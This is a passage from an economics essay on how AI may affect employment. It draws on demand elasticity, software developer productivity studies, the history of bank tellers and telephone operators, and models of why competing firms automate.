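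| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | +2.49% | 0.16 (1982) | −0.84% |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | +5.77% | 0.15 (2007) | −0.85% |

In a shorter account, *Automation and jobs*, Bessen explains the change by how much cloth people already owned. In the early nineteenth century the average adult had one set of clothes, and when cloth became cheaper, people bought a second. By the middle of the twentieth century most people had full wardrobes, so a further fall in price raised sales only slightly, for uses such as curtains.

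Bessen's model turns this into a demand curve. Each possible use of a product has some value to the buyer, who pays for every use worth more than the price. A price cut makes many more uses worthwhile when the price is high, but few when it is already low. For several common distributions of these values, he proves that demand is elastic above some price and inelastic below it.

An invented example shows how this affects jobs. Suppose the share of possible uses worth at least p dollars is e^(−p/10), so the elasticity of demand at price p is p/10. The industry starts with 100 workers and a price of $40, and its productivity keeps doubling.

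| Price | Share of possible uses that people buy | Elasticity at that price | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 2% | 4 | 100 |
| $20 | 14% | 2 | 369 |
| $10 | 37% | 1 | 502 |
| $5 | 61% | 0.5 | 414 |
| $2.50 | 78% | 0.25 | 266 |

Customers' tastes and the rate of technical progress stay constant in this example. Employment peaks when the elasticity reaches one and starts to fall with the next doubling.

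The history fits this pattern. Productivity in textiles and steel grew at similar rates when their workforces were expanding and when they were shrinking, so a change in the pace of mechanisation can't explain the reversal. That is a problem for any forecast based only on the size of AI's productivity gain. But the close fit of Bessen's curves to past employment is limited evidence, because a flexible curve can follow most smooth trends. He chose three industries that grew very large, so we can learn little from them about products that never became popular when they got cheaper. Foreign competition also cut jobs in textiles after 1995 and in steel after 1982. His employment estimates include the effect of population growth, which added customers much faster in the nineteenth century than it does now.

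The speed of AI matters more than the rule alone suggests. Output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than 800-fold between 1810 and 2011, doubling about every 20 years. If AI brings several doublings in one decade, an industry could go from adding jobs to cutting them within a single career. For this reason, Bessen limited his forecast to 10 or 20 years from 2018. He wrote that demand for financial and health services may be elastic now, but rapid price falls could saturate it. He also warned that AI might by then replace whole occupations.

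### When code became cheap

Software is the best current test of the rule, because AI took over much of code writing before it reached most other office work. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of doubling their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally check before they are added.

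In one study, the average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, using colleagues in the same month as a baseline, and estimated that AI multiplied output by about 1.46. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 for all developers at once, and the researchers couldn't tell how much of it was due to AI. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

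The company found a use for the extra code. Its total pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1, more than the rise per developer, which implies that about 50% more people were submitting code. A company that wanted a fixed amount of code could have halved its number of developers instead. This is weak evidence of elastic demand, because the company may have been growing for other reasons, some of the new contributors were probably managers who had gone back to coding, and a target that counts pull requests encourages people to submit them whether or not customers want the result.

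The cost of code did fall roughly in proportion. By April 2026 the company was spending $856 a month per developer on its main AI coding tool. *The data does not show mass unemployment* (Lemire, 2026) puts average pay for US developers at $148,000 a year, so at that rate the tool added about 7% to pay while output doubled. But customers don't buy pull requests, and someone has to check them. The number of people reviewing code grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, but that measure misses slow damage such as code that nobody understands.

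Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked at what happens further along, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The gains shrank at each stage between writing code and giving it to users:

| Stage | Output after adopting all the AI tools, relative to before |
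|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (packaged versions of a program) | 1.3 times |

The extra code has to wait for people to test it, approve it and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next. Unlike the elasticity of demand, this measures how easily one input can replace another, and a value of 0.25 means the two are needed in nearly fixed proportions. With their fitted values, an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by at most about 59% if people there worked no more than before.

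This changes what the elasticity rule predicts, because A should measure what customers pay for. If A is 2.8, the rise in commits, employment would be multiplied by 0.60 at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 1.67 at an elasticity of 1.5. If A is 1.3, the rise in releases, it would be multiplied by 0.88 and 1.14. Bottlenecks after the code is written therefore reduce job losses when demand is inelastic and limit hiring when it is elastic. The true value of A may be higher than 1.3, since a release can contain more improvements than it used to.

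The same study offers some evidence on demand. The number of new apps on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on Apple's, Google's or Chrome's stores, and the share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings went from 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues can't say whether the new apps are poor or people haven't found them.

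Flat use of phone apps may reflect saturated demand, since people have only so many hours to spend on them. But most apps were already free or nearly free, so cheaper code hardly lowered the price to users. The app stores also leave out the software that companies write for themselves or sell to other companies, where a large backlog of wanted features could make demand much more elastic. The two studies show that a company can absorb twice as much code and that much of the extra output in consumer apps has gone unused, but they don't settle whether demand for programmers is elastic.

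Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, expect the bottlenecks to last. They divide software work into deciding what to build, building it and delivering it, and argue that AI, however capable, shortens only the building. That is hard to square with what happened at He and colleagues' company, which moved much of its code review, a part of delivery, to machines within months. Demirer and colleagues also find that newer tools raise output at later stages than older ones did. If that continues, gains in output per programmer will move closer to the gains in code, and the number of programmers will depend much more on demand. By Lemire's count, the United States had more software developers relative to its population in 2025 than in 2021, and their average pay was slightly higher. Elastic demand would produce this result, but for most of that period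 AI agents could not yet do long pieces of work.

### Easy tasks and expert tasks

The elasticity rule treats workers as interchangeable, so it gives the number of people an industry needs at a given wage but not who can do the remaining work. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that automation also changes the supply of qualified workers. If machines take the easy tasks, the remaining work is harder on average, so fewer people qualify and pay rises. Automating the expert tasks lets more people do the remaining work, so employment rises and pay falls.

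For example, computers took over the easy tasks of accounting clerks and the expert tasks of inventory clerks. The table shows how far the two occupations diverged.

| Occupation | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

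To test the idea beyond two occupations, Autor and Thompson compared the tasks that official descriptions listed for 303 occupations in 1977 and 2018. They scored each task's expertise by its vocabulary, reasoning that specialist work needs words that are rare in ordinary writing and typical of one field. Occupations that came to require more expertise gained pay but lost jobs relative to other occupations. A one-standard-deviation increase in expertise was associated with about 18% higher pay. But occupations that gained tasks gained both jobs and pay, as they would if demand for their work had grown.

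Saturated demand could also explain the loss of accounting clerks' jobs. Autor and Thompson rule this out in their model by assuming that the elasticity of demand is above one, but they acknowledge that saturation is a plausible alternative. The rise in pay favours their explanation, since falling demand by itself should push pay down. But if the worst-paid clerks left, average pay would have risen even if nobody who stayed got a raise. Online shopping could also explain the growth in inventory clerks, because it created enormous demand for warehouse work. The pattern across 303 occupations is stronger evidence than either example.

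Whether a task counts as expert depends on the job. Writing simple code is a minor chore for a senior engineer but a beginner's main skill. When AI writes that code, the senior engineer's work becomes more specialised, while the beginner loses the skill that justified their wage. The order in which tasks disappear also matters. Autor and Thompson note that at Amazon, software first removed much of the thinking from warehouse jobs, and the company hired huge numbers of people. Robots are now taking over the physical work, which could leave fewer jobs that are more technical and better paid.

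Growth in an occupation may not help the people already in it. Research that Papanikolaou summarises tracked the earnings of American workers between 1980 and 2010. When a new technology raised demand for an occupation, newcomers earned more, but existing workers' earnings fell modestly on average. Older and relatively well-paid workers lost the most, often because they had lost their jobs.

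## Making a job unnecessary instead of automating it

The elasticity rule assumes that people who buy more of a service will keep buying it in a form that needs the worker, but they may stop. Bank customers visited tellers to cash cheques or check balances. Once they could do that at home, cheaper counter service no longer brought them in.

A firm can make a job unnecessary by changing the product, the service or who does the work. This is often easier than automating the job, because the new arrangement doesn't have to match the worker at every task. Customers only have to prefer it, and they may prefer something worse if it is cheaper or saves them a trip.

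### Oks's argument

*Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026) is the best-known statement of this idea. David Oks is a researcher at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to *How AI Will Erase Entire Industries Without Automating Them* (Romero, 2026). Oks was responding to the US vice president, J. D. Vance, who had told an interviewer that there are more bank tellers today than when banks first installed ATMs.

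Oks argues that people stay in their posts even when machines do most of their tasks, because firms organise work around people. Opening hours, forms, approvals and customers' habits are all based on having a person in each post, so a machine that takes over part of a post keeps running into situations that need a person. He calls this fitting capital into "a labor-shaped hole". The O-ring models lead to a similar conclusion because the tasks in them depend on one another.

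His next premise is that someone eventually finds a way to deliver the service without the old tasks. When people pay by card or phone, for example, they need fewer banknotes, so bank tellers have less cash to count. He concludes that this is when workers lose their jobs and when a technology brings its largest gains in output. He expects little displacement and disappointing productivity while firms fit AI into existing jobs. He sees the real threat in companies designed around AI from the start.

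The inference that people stay is the weakest step, because a job can survive while far fewer people hold it. Steel mills kept making steel in much the same kind of plant, and their customers kept buying it, but most of the production jobs still disappeared once demand had become inelastic. Oks's claim that it is "paradigm replacement, not task automation, that actually displaces workers" is too strong.

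The word "paradigm" is also a problem, because if we call a change a new paradigm only after the jobs have gone, the claim can never be wrong. Cash machines changed how people banked too, since customers could serve themselves when branches were closed. A fairer test is whether customers still have to come to the place where the worker is. Cash machines left them with plenty of reasons to visit a branch, and mobile banking removed most of them.

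### What cash machines did to tellers

Chemical Bank installed the first American cash machine on Long Island in 1969. Few banks followed until 1977, when Citibank spent $50 million to put machines in its branches. At one branch in Queens, most customers preferred to wait in line for a teller. Banks persisted because a transaction cost them 27 cents at a machine and $1.07 at the counter. The country had about 100,000 machines by 1990, according to Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015). By 2015 it had about 400,000. Over the same era, Oks reports, the average number of tellers per branch fell from 21 to about 13.

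The total number of tellers did not fall. Oks takes his explanation from the economist David Autor. Branches with fewer tellers cost less to run, so banks opened more of them, and tellers spent less time counting cash and more selling credit cards, loans and investments. Between 1988 and 2004, tellers per branch fell by more than a third while the number of urban branches rose by more than 40%.

Oks calls this a classic Jevons effect, but Autor's figures support at most a rough balance between teller jobs lost at existing branches and those added at new ones. Suppose banks have 2,100 tellers, 21 at each of 100 branches. If they cut each branch's tellers by a third and open 40 more branches, they have 140 branches with 14 tellers each, or 1,960 tellers, 7% fewer than before. With 13 tellers per branch, the total is 1,820, a fall of 13%. To keep 2,100 tellers, they would have to open between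 50 and 62 new branches. Autor's figures are lower bounds, so the true total may have held steady.

Cash machines account for only some of the new branches, because lawmakers also loosened restrictions on where banks could open them during the same period. If deregulation brought half of the new branches, the machines alone would have led to 120 branches with 14 tellers each, or 1,680 tellers, a fifth fewer than at the start.

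Most of the growth in teller numbers may also have come before cash machines were common. Lewis (2026), in *The Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, gives just under 300,000 tellers in 1970 and about 600,000 by 2010, while Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, describes the total as broadly stable from 1980 to 2010. If both are right, the number doubled mainly in the 1970s, and in 1975 there were still only 31 cash machines per million Americans. The popular story that cash machines created teller jobs therefore has little support. More plausibly, cheaper branches and looser rules roughly made up for the jobs lost at each counter.

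The totals themselves differ a great deal between sources:

| Year | All tellers, official counts | Full-time tellers, according to Oks |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 526,750 | – |
| 2010 | 560,000 | 332,000 |
| 2011 | 544,150 | – |
| 2016 | 502,700 | 235,000 |
| 2022 | – | 164,000 |
| 2025 | 339,200 | – |

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, about 27% of tellers worked part-time in 2010. Excluding them lowers its total from 560,000 to about 409,000, which explains roughly two thirds of the gap between the official figure and the one Oks uses. The rest probably comes from the use of a different survey. The 600,000 figure looks like the official count, generously rounded up.

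Both columns show a large fall, but at different speeds. The number of full-time tellers fell by 29% between 2010 and 2016, while the number of all tellers fell by only 10%. By 2025 the official count was 39% below its 2010 level, and about three quarters of that loss came after 2016. Oks also overstates the decline when he says that there are far fewer tellers than when the cash machine appeared. The 339,200 tellers of 2025 slightly outnumber those Lewis gives for 1970, so Vance may be right about the raw number, although the American workforce has roughly doubled since 1970. But anyone who cites tellers as proof that technology spares jobs has to explain why 220,000 teller jobs disappeared after 2010.

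### Why the branches emptied

Apple introduced the iPhone in 2007, and the first banking apps followed in 2008. The number of commercial bank branches per person peaked in 2009 and has since fallen by nearly 30%, mostly in wealthier areas, where people adopted digital banking first. Bank of America closed about 40% of its branches between 2008 and 2025. Newer firms such as Revolut offered banking only through an app, with no branches.

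Branch closures account for about half of the lost teller jobs. The US population grew by roughly a tenth over the period, so a 30% fall in branches per head means about 23% fewer branches. The number of tellers fell by 39%, so the remaining branches must also have cut their tellers by about a fifth on average.

It is less certain that the phone caused the closures than Oks's title suggests. A reader commenting on the essay noted that people had been banking by computer for years, citing a 2005 Pew poll in which 44% of respondents already did. Yet in official employer surveys, the number of tellers rose slightly, from 526,750 in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* to 544,150 in its *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011*. Online banking was evidently not enough by itself to reduce the number of tellers. One likely reason is that a website could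 show a balance and pay a bill but couldn't take in a paper cheque, which a phone can do with its camera.

Cheque deposits by phone also needed a change in the law. Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* credits the Check 21 Act of 2003, which allowed banks to process an image of a cheque instead of the original. Schickling points to a 2000 law that gave electronic signatures the same standing as ink, so customers could sign for bank services without visiting a branch. Mobile banking as Americans know it depended on both laws, but they took effect years before the number of tellers fell, so neither set off the fall by itself.

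Customers had also begun to leave branches before they had the apps. Schickling reports that 36% of bank customers named the branch as their main way of banking in 2007, the year the iPhone came out, and 9% did in 2025. Nearly two thirds therefore already did most of their banking by cash machine, telephone or website in 2007. Banks may have been slow to close branches that many customers were using less.

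Another possibility is that banks had opened too many branches. The Bureau of Labor Statistics wrote in its outlook for 2010 to 2020 that some areas had an abundance of banks, and it expected expansion to slow. If so, the building boom that began with deregulation would have ended even without the iPhone. Oks rules out the financial crisis of 2008 because there were about as many tellers in 2010 as in 2007. But low interest rates in the following years made branch deposits less valuable to banks, which gave them another reason to close branches. The pandemic then kept customers away from counters for months.

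Mobile banking is still the best explanation for why the fall lasted, since branches did not return when the banks recovered or when the pandemic ended. But "the iPhone" is shorthand for phones, the online systems behind them, two laws and a surplus of branches. Customers stopped needing tellers because a new way of banking developed piece by piece over more than a decade, without anyone having to build a machine that could do everything a teller does.

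Forecasters underestimated the loss of teller jobs even when they knew about the threat. In the same outlook, the Bureau of Labor Statistics said online and mobile banking would reduce demand for tellers, but it projected a 1% rise in teller jobs by 2020. Its later outlook, reproduced by CareerPlanner, projected a loss of 41,700 jobs between 2016 and 2026. By 2025, the occupation had already lost 163,500, nearly four times as many. The pandemic accounts for some of that error. The Bureau now projects a further loss of 44,700 by 2035.

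### The same kind of app without layoffs

In June 2018 a large Latin American bank launched an app that let customers open accounts, apply for credit cards and take out small loans by themselves. The bank laid nobody off. It had promised to keep its staff of more than 10,000, and it grew enough to make cuts unnecessary. *Reorganizing Work Inside the Firm* (Brandimarti, Minni and colleagues, 2026) tracks what those employees did with the time the app saved them.

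The bank's account managers, who sell most of its products, helped customers in the branches set up the app and earned money for the transactions they brought in. Output per worker rose by roughly 20%. The bank also gained new clients, especially in areas where it had few.

Management wanted account managers to use the freed time for loans to small businesses. Those loans are harder work, because someone has to find local firms, get to know their owners and judge whether they can repay. Instead, the account managers sold more of the simple products, which the bank's performance scores still rewarded and the app had made easier to sell. They changed only when the bank began to rewrite the scores in January 2021 and let them handle small-business loans without a specialist. Long-serving employees changed more slowly than newer ones. Good managers sped up the change, but mostly among the newer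 staff.

In Gans and Goldfarb's model, a worker relieved of routine tasks moves straight to the remaining valuable ones. At this bank, the move required a decision by management and took two and a half years, which supports Oks's premise that machines are hard to fit into existing workplaces. It also suggests that someone had to organise the change when tellers became salespeople in the 1980s and 1990s.

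The study fits his account of mobile banking less well. A similar app eliminated hundreds of thousands of jobs in the United States but none at this bank. That is partly because the bank had promised not to lay anyone off, so we can't tell what it would have done otherwise. The study also focuses on account managers rather than tellers. Demand probably mattered too. Where many people have no bank account, an app brings in new customers, much as cheap cloth did in the early nineteenth century. Most Americans already had an account, so mobile banking mainly moved existing customers away from the counter.

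### Handing the work to the customer

Closing the branch left some of the teller's work to customers, who now type in the payee's details and photograph the cheque themselves. Carl Benedikt Frey, the Oxford economist who co-wrote the 2013 forecast about accountants, expects AI to do the same to much more skilled work. In a Financial Times column summarised by AI Directory, he says people should ask whether the customer can do without a job instead of whether a machine can do it.

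Frey (2026), in *This Is Why You're Drowning in Busywork*, uses the laundress as his main example. In nineteenth-century cities, even families who cooked and sewed for themselves paid someone else to wash their clothes. Laundresses became unnecessary when households got running water, electricity and washing machines and did the laundry themselves. Nobody built a machine that could do the laundress's whole job of hauling water, boiling linen, scrubbing, starching and ironing. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan found that housewives then did more laundry than before, because families changed their clothes more often.

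Customers can take over a job with a result that a professional would be ashamed of. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that an accountant would save a client $500 in tax and a client working with AI would save $420:

| | Accountant | Client with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tax saved | $500 | $420 |
| Cost | $300 | $30 |
| Client's own time | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| Net gain if the client's hour is worth $20 | $180 | $330 |
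| Net gain if the client's hour is worth $100 | $100 | $90 |

The accountant does better work but still loses the client who values an hour at $20, unless the fee drops to $150. This client accepts a result that is 16% worse, whereas in the ten-task example only a machine far better than the original worker could take over the last task without loss.

Hiring the accountant makes sense only for clients whose time is worth more than $95 an hour. Some of those clients will probably do without one anyway because, as Frey notes, people tend to overlook the value of their own time when they save a fee. If an AI agent gathers the documents and fills in the forms, and the client spends half an hour checking them, doing without the accountant is the better choice whatever the client's time is worth. Agents therefore make Frey's warning about jobs more serious, but they also reduce the busywork he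 complains about.

His evidence so far shows how people use AI, not how much work professionals have lost. About one in four Americans used AI to help with their taxes, and by January 2026 more than 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT about their health. Some of this use replaces paid work and some of it is new. One family used the chatbot Claude to find errors in a $195,000 hospital bill and cut it to under $33,000, but they might not have hired anyone to check it otherwise. A patient who asks a chatbot about a symptom may still see a doctor, perhaps sooner.

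Frey also acknowledges that customers get less expertise from a tool than from a good accountant, who would also point out questions they didn't know to ask. He followed ChatGPT's advice on trapping a rat in his garden but didn't catch it.

An adequate result is enough only when the customer is the one who has to be satisfied, so jobs whose results must convince a third party are harder to hand to customers. A company can't audit its own accounts with a chatbot, however good the audit, because the audit exists to convince the bank and the regulator. Within accounting, household tax returns look much more vulnerable than audits.

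Online booking let travellers search for flights and compare hotels without a travel agent. Silicon Continent, citing Ernie Tedeschi of Stripe Economics, reports that employment of travel agents is now more than 60% below its peak in the dot-com years. Booking was only weakly bundled with the rest of the job, so it was easy to separate. The remaining agents charge for planning and advice, and belong to luxury networks that can get their clients upgrades. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025.

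The pay gain for the agents who stayed is much smaller than the loss from the jobs that disappeared. If the number of agents fell from 100 to 40 and their pay rose by 14% relative to average private pay, the occupation's total earnings fell by more than half on the same measure. Some of the rise in average pay may also have come from the closing of agencies that sold cheap tickets and paid the lowest wages. People travel more than they did in 2000, so falling demand for travel can't explain the lost jobs.

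### Telephone operators: a job that a machine did take

Telephone operators are evidence against the view that automation rarely removes a job. They connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard, a task that machines eventually took over. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a mechanical switch in 1889. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919 and converted its last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in 1978.

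Feigenbaum and Gross (2023), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, ask why AT&T took almost 90 years to automate telephone switching. The company had capital, good managers, its own equipment factory and a pressing reason to automate. A network with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion possible connections, so the work of connecting calls grew much faster than the number of customers. By the 1920s operators made up more than half of the company's workforce. In 1917 its engineers expected mechanical switching to reduce the need for operators by 70% to 80%.

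Besides connecting calls, operators looked up numbers, timed calls, wrote billing tickets and dealt with callers in trouble, and the rest of the business relied on this work. Feigenbaum and Gross call connecting calls an "integral task", meaning one that interacts with so many others that a firm can't change it without changing them too. AT&T had to find new ways to bill, handle emergencies and set prices that regulators would accept. Callers used to ask for an exchange by name, so the company put letters on the dial to let them spell the first part of a number. It also had to teach the public to dial, through newspapers, radio and film previews.

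This is friction of the kind Oks describes, but it explains only part of the delay. In pilot tests in the early 1900s the machines saved nothing, and they didn't match operators for speed and accuracy until about 1917. In small towns they didn't pay for themselves until the technology improved or the town grew. Once AT&T had a machine that worked, it moved faster than you would expect from the 90 years. Its network was 32% dial by 1930 and 60% by 1940, despite the Depression. As a monopoly, AT&T also had no rival to hurry it, although Feigenbaum and Gross argue that the way regulators set its prices, if anything, encouraged it to invest.

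Automation and self-service together eliminated most telephone operators' jobs. The machine did part of the work, and callers looked up and dialled numbers themselves, a chore some of them resented. But people went on making the same calls over the same network, which contradicts the strong claim that only a new paradigm displaces workers. The history does support the weaker claim that a firm can take decades to automate a whole job when much of its other work depends on that job.

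In each city, however, the change was abrupt. The number of young women working as operators fell by 50% to 80% after a switch to dial, according to Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) in *Answering the Call of Automation*. They compared cities that switched before 1940 with similar ones that hadn't, and used family trees from a genealogy website to track women between censuses even after they married and changed their names.

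Operators in cities that switched were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators ten years later, about a third below the usual rate. The oldest operators lost the most, and those over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all. Women who still had jobs tended to be in occupations that paid about 5% less than those of comparable operators in other cities. The average effects are modest partly because many women at the time left paid work when they married, whether or not their exchange had switched. The loss was larger for women who had planned to make a career of operating.

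A 1933 government survey followed 78 operators who had lost their jobs in two cities. A year later, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had jobs in other industries, leaving 27 in neither group. Many had spent time unemployed and then earned less.

Women who came of working age after the switch did much better. They were as likely to have a job as women in cities that still had operators, mostly because secretarial and restaurant work grew. An earlier summary, *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021), reports that those aged 19 to 22 found jobs with similar pay, while those aged 16 to 18 were more likely to end up in lower-paid ones.

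The productivity effect can't explain this recovery, because mechanical switching did little to raise productivity. Much of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which looks like the reinstatement effect. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Depression.

The recovery is encouraging, but the shock was small compared with what AI might bring. Only about 2% of working young, white, American-born women were telephone operators, and offices were hiring typists at the time. If AI had taken over both switchboards and typing in the same decade, the next generation would have had fewer other jobs to take.

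### Waiting for the redesign

Factory owners also waited decades for the full benefit of electricity, and for a similar reason, as the economist Paul David described in 1990. Commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share took about 20 more years to reach half.

Many of the first factories to adopt electricity replaced the steam engine with one large motor. The motor turned the same overhead shafts and belts, so machines still had to stand where the shafts could reach them, often on several floors of a narrow building. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, on a single floor, and stop one without stopping the rest. Factory productivity rose sharply in the 1920s, about 40 years after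 the first power stations opened.

We can learn from electricity when the gains in output come, but little about jobs, since a redesigned factory may need more workers or fewer. Not every technology needs a redesign. Farmers adopted hybrid seed corn quickly, according to Feigenbaum and Gross, because they could grow it much as they had grown the old kind. Some uses of AI are similar, such as a bank adding a better fraud detector to its payment system without changing anything else.

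Where AI does require a redesign, the wait may well be shorter than it was for electricity. Factory owners had to wait for old buildings to wear out, while many office firms mainly have to change software and procedures, as the software company did with its code reviews. Laws and habits will still take time to change, as they did in banking. Oks himself expects AI to be able to build the new kinds of organisation eventually, and he doesn't see why people would have to be part of them. His essay is therefore less reassuring about the long term than its opening argument suggests.

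Schickling thinks AI is still closer to its "ATM phase", in which it takes over tasks but leaves the structure of work alone. That may well describe most firms in 2026, but it doesn't show how long the phase will last. Teller numbers were steady for about three decades, and nothing in them in 2010 suggested that they would fall 39% over the next 15 years. To predict that, a forecaster would have had to look at customers, nearly two thirds of whom had already stopped using the branch as their main way to bank.

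## Why competing firms keep automating

A firm can wait years before it reorganises around a new technology, but its competitors may not. Each firm decides by comparing costs, and once one finds a cheaper way to work, waiting becomes expensive for the others.

### The adoption rule

A firm uses AI for a task when the computing power, including failed attempts, and the time people spend reviewing and correcting the result together cost less than having a person do the task. Esposito and Zhang (2026) build a model of the whole economy on this rule in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*. If a firm pays w for a person to do the task and p for the computing power, and review and correction take a share v of the original time, the task costs p + vw with AI. The firm therefore adopts AI if p is less than (1 − v)w.

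Suppose a task takes a person one hour at a wage of $40, and the compute costs $2.

| Review time, as a share of the original hour | Cost of review | Total cost with AI | Does the firm use AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $12.00 | $14.00 | Yes |
| 60% | $24.00 | $26.00 | Yes |
| 95% | $38.00 | $40.00 | No difference |
| 97% | $38.80 | $40.80 | No |

When checking takes nearly as long as the work itself, cheaper compute saves a firm little. If review takes 97% as long as the task, even free compute would save only $1.20 a task. If it takes 30% as long, the firm would keep using AI until compute cost $28 a task, 14 times the assumed $2. Higher wages favour AI because they raise the cost of doing the task by hand more than the cost of review, and don't change the cost of compute. With review at 97%, AI is cheaper once the wage passes about $67 an hour.

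The AI doesn't have to be as good as the person it replaces. The $2 might pay for four attempts at 50 cents each, three of which fail. The firm needs only one acceptable result, so it still comes out ahead as long as someone can check all four attempts in the 18 minutes of review. In the ten-task example, by contrast, nobody corrected the machine's work, so its faults ended up in the product.

Mistakes that get past the reviewer can reverse the decision to automate. With review at 30%, the firm saves $26 a task, but it loses that saving if AI adds one serious error per hundred tasks and each error costs more than $2,600. In the model of Banerjee and colleagues, which includes such losses, a task goes entirely to AI or entirely to people, whichever is cheaper, unless a rule requires some human share. A small fall in AI's price or error rate can therefore shift all of the work to AI at once.

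Firms may also automate for reasons other than saving wages. *But I Like Doing This!* (Gans, 2026) considers workers who enjoy part of their job and put unpaid time into it, such as a programmer who likes polishing code. An hourly contract can set a minimum time for each task but no maximum, so a firm that wants workers to spend less time on the enjoyable task may automate it.

### The last task pays best

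The savings also have to cover the cost of connecting AI to a firm's records and training the staff. If integration costs $100,000, a firm that does the task 10,000 times a year saves $260,000 a year and recovers the money in under five months. A firm that does it 200 times a year saves $5,200 a year and needs 19 years, before interest. Small firms may do better to wait until a supplier builds the AI into software they already use and spreads the fixed cost over thousands of customers.

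Integration costs may help explain why workers have adopted AI faster than firms, since a worker can paste a document into a chatbot without any integration. Esposito and Zhang cite surveys in which 45% of employed American adults used generative AI for their jobs by the second quarter of 2026, while 24% of businesses with employees used AI by October. Part of the gap arises because the business figure counts each firm equally, and most firms are small while large ones employ many of the workers.

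Spending the same amount on automation is worth far more to a firm when it removes the last task people do in a job. Imas and his co-author describe a firm that must spend $10 million to automate one task. If that is the only task people still do in the job, the firm can stop paying for the job altogether, but if 19 others remain, it still needs someone to do them.

Suppose 100 people do a job and each costs the firm $100,000 a year. If only one task still needs them, automating it saves $10 million a year, so a $10 million investment pays for itself in one year. If the task is one of 20 that take equal time, automating it frees 5% of everyone's time, worth $500,000 a year, and the same investment takes 20 years to pay for itself. Even that saving requires the firm to manage with 95 people or sell the extra output, unless workers do the other 19 tasks much better because they can focus on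 them.

Firms are therefore likely to invest more in automating narrow jobs, so Imas and his co-author think long-haul lorry drivers, who leave loading and logistics to others, are at more risk than many office workers with higher exposure scores.

The focus effect gives drivers little protection, because they already spend the day on a single task. A machine only has to drive about as well as they do now. A driverless lorry could also cover perhaps twice the distance in a day, since US rules allow a lorry driver at most 11 hours at the wheel before a long rest.

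Many drivers are in their fifties and have driven for decades, and few other jobs open to people without a degree are as good. Like driving, warehouse work such as picking and packing involves a narrow set of tasks, and some firms outside the United States already run "dark" warehouses around the clock with very few people.

All this is a prediction about incentives. The usual figure of three million American drivers overstates how many are at risk soon, because driverless lorries still run only on a limited set of routes, while many of these drivers work in cities, carry goods to the door and deal with customers. Some office jobs are also narrow. A call-centre agent who only answers routine questions about orders has a narrow job with a high exposure score.

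### When a rival automates

Unlike AT&T, which had a telephone monopoly, most firms have rivals. In a hypothetical market, ten firms each charge $44 for a service that takes $40 of labour. One of them adopts AI, cuts its cost to $14 and lowers its price to $36. It now makes $22 on each sale instead of $4. Unless the other nine also automate, they must either match the new price and lose $4 on every sale or charge more and lose customers.

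So the other firms automate too, and competition brings the price down to near $18. The first firm's extra profit disappears, and customers get most of the gain. An owner who wants to keep the staff can do so only while enough customers will pay more than the going price, or while regulation or a long contract protects the firm from competition.

Some of the pressure to automate comes before any prices change. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the roles unnecessary and that he expected most companies to reach the same conclusion within a year. Executives have reasons to credit AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, but after a statement like that, investors may still ask other companies why they haven't done the same.

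### Whether markets automate too much

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that competition may push firms to automate more than is good even for the firms themselves. A firm that replaces workers with AI keeps all the savings. But those workers are also customers, and they then spend less at every firm in the market, so most of the lost sales fall on the firm's rivals.

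In one example, AI does a task for 30% of the wage, workers who lose their jobs recover 30% of their lost income, and workers spend half of their income on what these firms sell. At a wage of $40, a firm saves $28 on each task it automates. The worker's income falls by $28, which reduces the firms' total sales by $14. If ten firms share that loss equally, the firm that automated the task loses only $1.40 in sales.

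Each task is harder to automate than the last. If integrating the next one costs $40 times the share of tasks the firm has already automated, the firm stops when that cost reaches $28 minus its own lost sales.

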